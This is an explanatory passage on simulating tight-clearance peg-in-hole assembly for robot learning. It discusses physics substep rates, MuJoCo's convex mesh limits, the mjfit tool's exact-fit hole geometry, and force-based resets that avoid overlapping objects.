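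Shorter substeps reduce how far simulated bodies can overlap between contact checks. Tang and colleagues ran their physics 120 times per simulated second, the highest rate they considered practical with their computers. A peg moving at 0.1 m/s travels 0.83 mm in one such substep, more than the clearance between peg and hole. Bronars and colleagues ran theirs 1,000 times per simulated second, so the same peg would move 0.1 mm per substep, but this takes about eight times as many physics calculations. Shorter substeps don't correct a wrongly shaped hole, and with hard contact they can make an existing overlap push the bodies apart faster.

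Better object shapes in the simulator can save time. MuJoCo treats each solid mesh as convex, which fills in any hole. The usual automatic remedies are to split the part into many convex pieces or to store the distance to its surface throughout the surrounding space. Bronars and colleagues found that splitting leaves material inside the hole, and that storing distances misses contacts and rounds off the rim. When they dropped a centred peg from 1 mm above a matching hole, it stopped on the rim or jammed with each of the existing methods at its default settings.

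Their own tool, mjfit, builds the plate around the hole from pieces that fit the outline exactly, with straight edges in place of curves. For a round hole with n sides and a clearance of c, the only error is extra space at the corners:

c × (1 / cos(π/n) − 1).

With 16 sides and 1 mm of clearance, that is 0.02 mm. The peg fell cleanly through. On an ordinary processor, the tool was about ten times faster than the stored-distance method at equal or better accuracy, and it made it possible to run 12,288 simulations at once, each with different parts. It works only for pegs, holes, gears and threads that the program generates itself, so it can't repair a scanned mug or a basket.

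Developers can also prevent overlap at resets. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) applies a force to the objects, runs the physics for a short time and then removes the force, rather than placing the objects directly in random positions, where they might overlap the robot's hand. This adds a few physics steps to each reset.

According to the earlier estimate, extra rendering after a reset adds significant computing time mainly when thousands of simulations run at once. The time needed to simulate intersection-free contact, as in Chen and colleagues' simulator, depends on how many surfaces are close together. Developers would therefore need to time it on their own task and compare the slowdown with the share of episodes their filter now discards.
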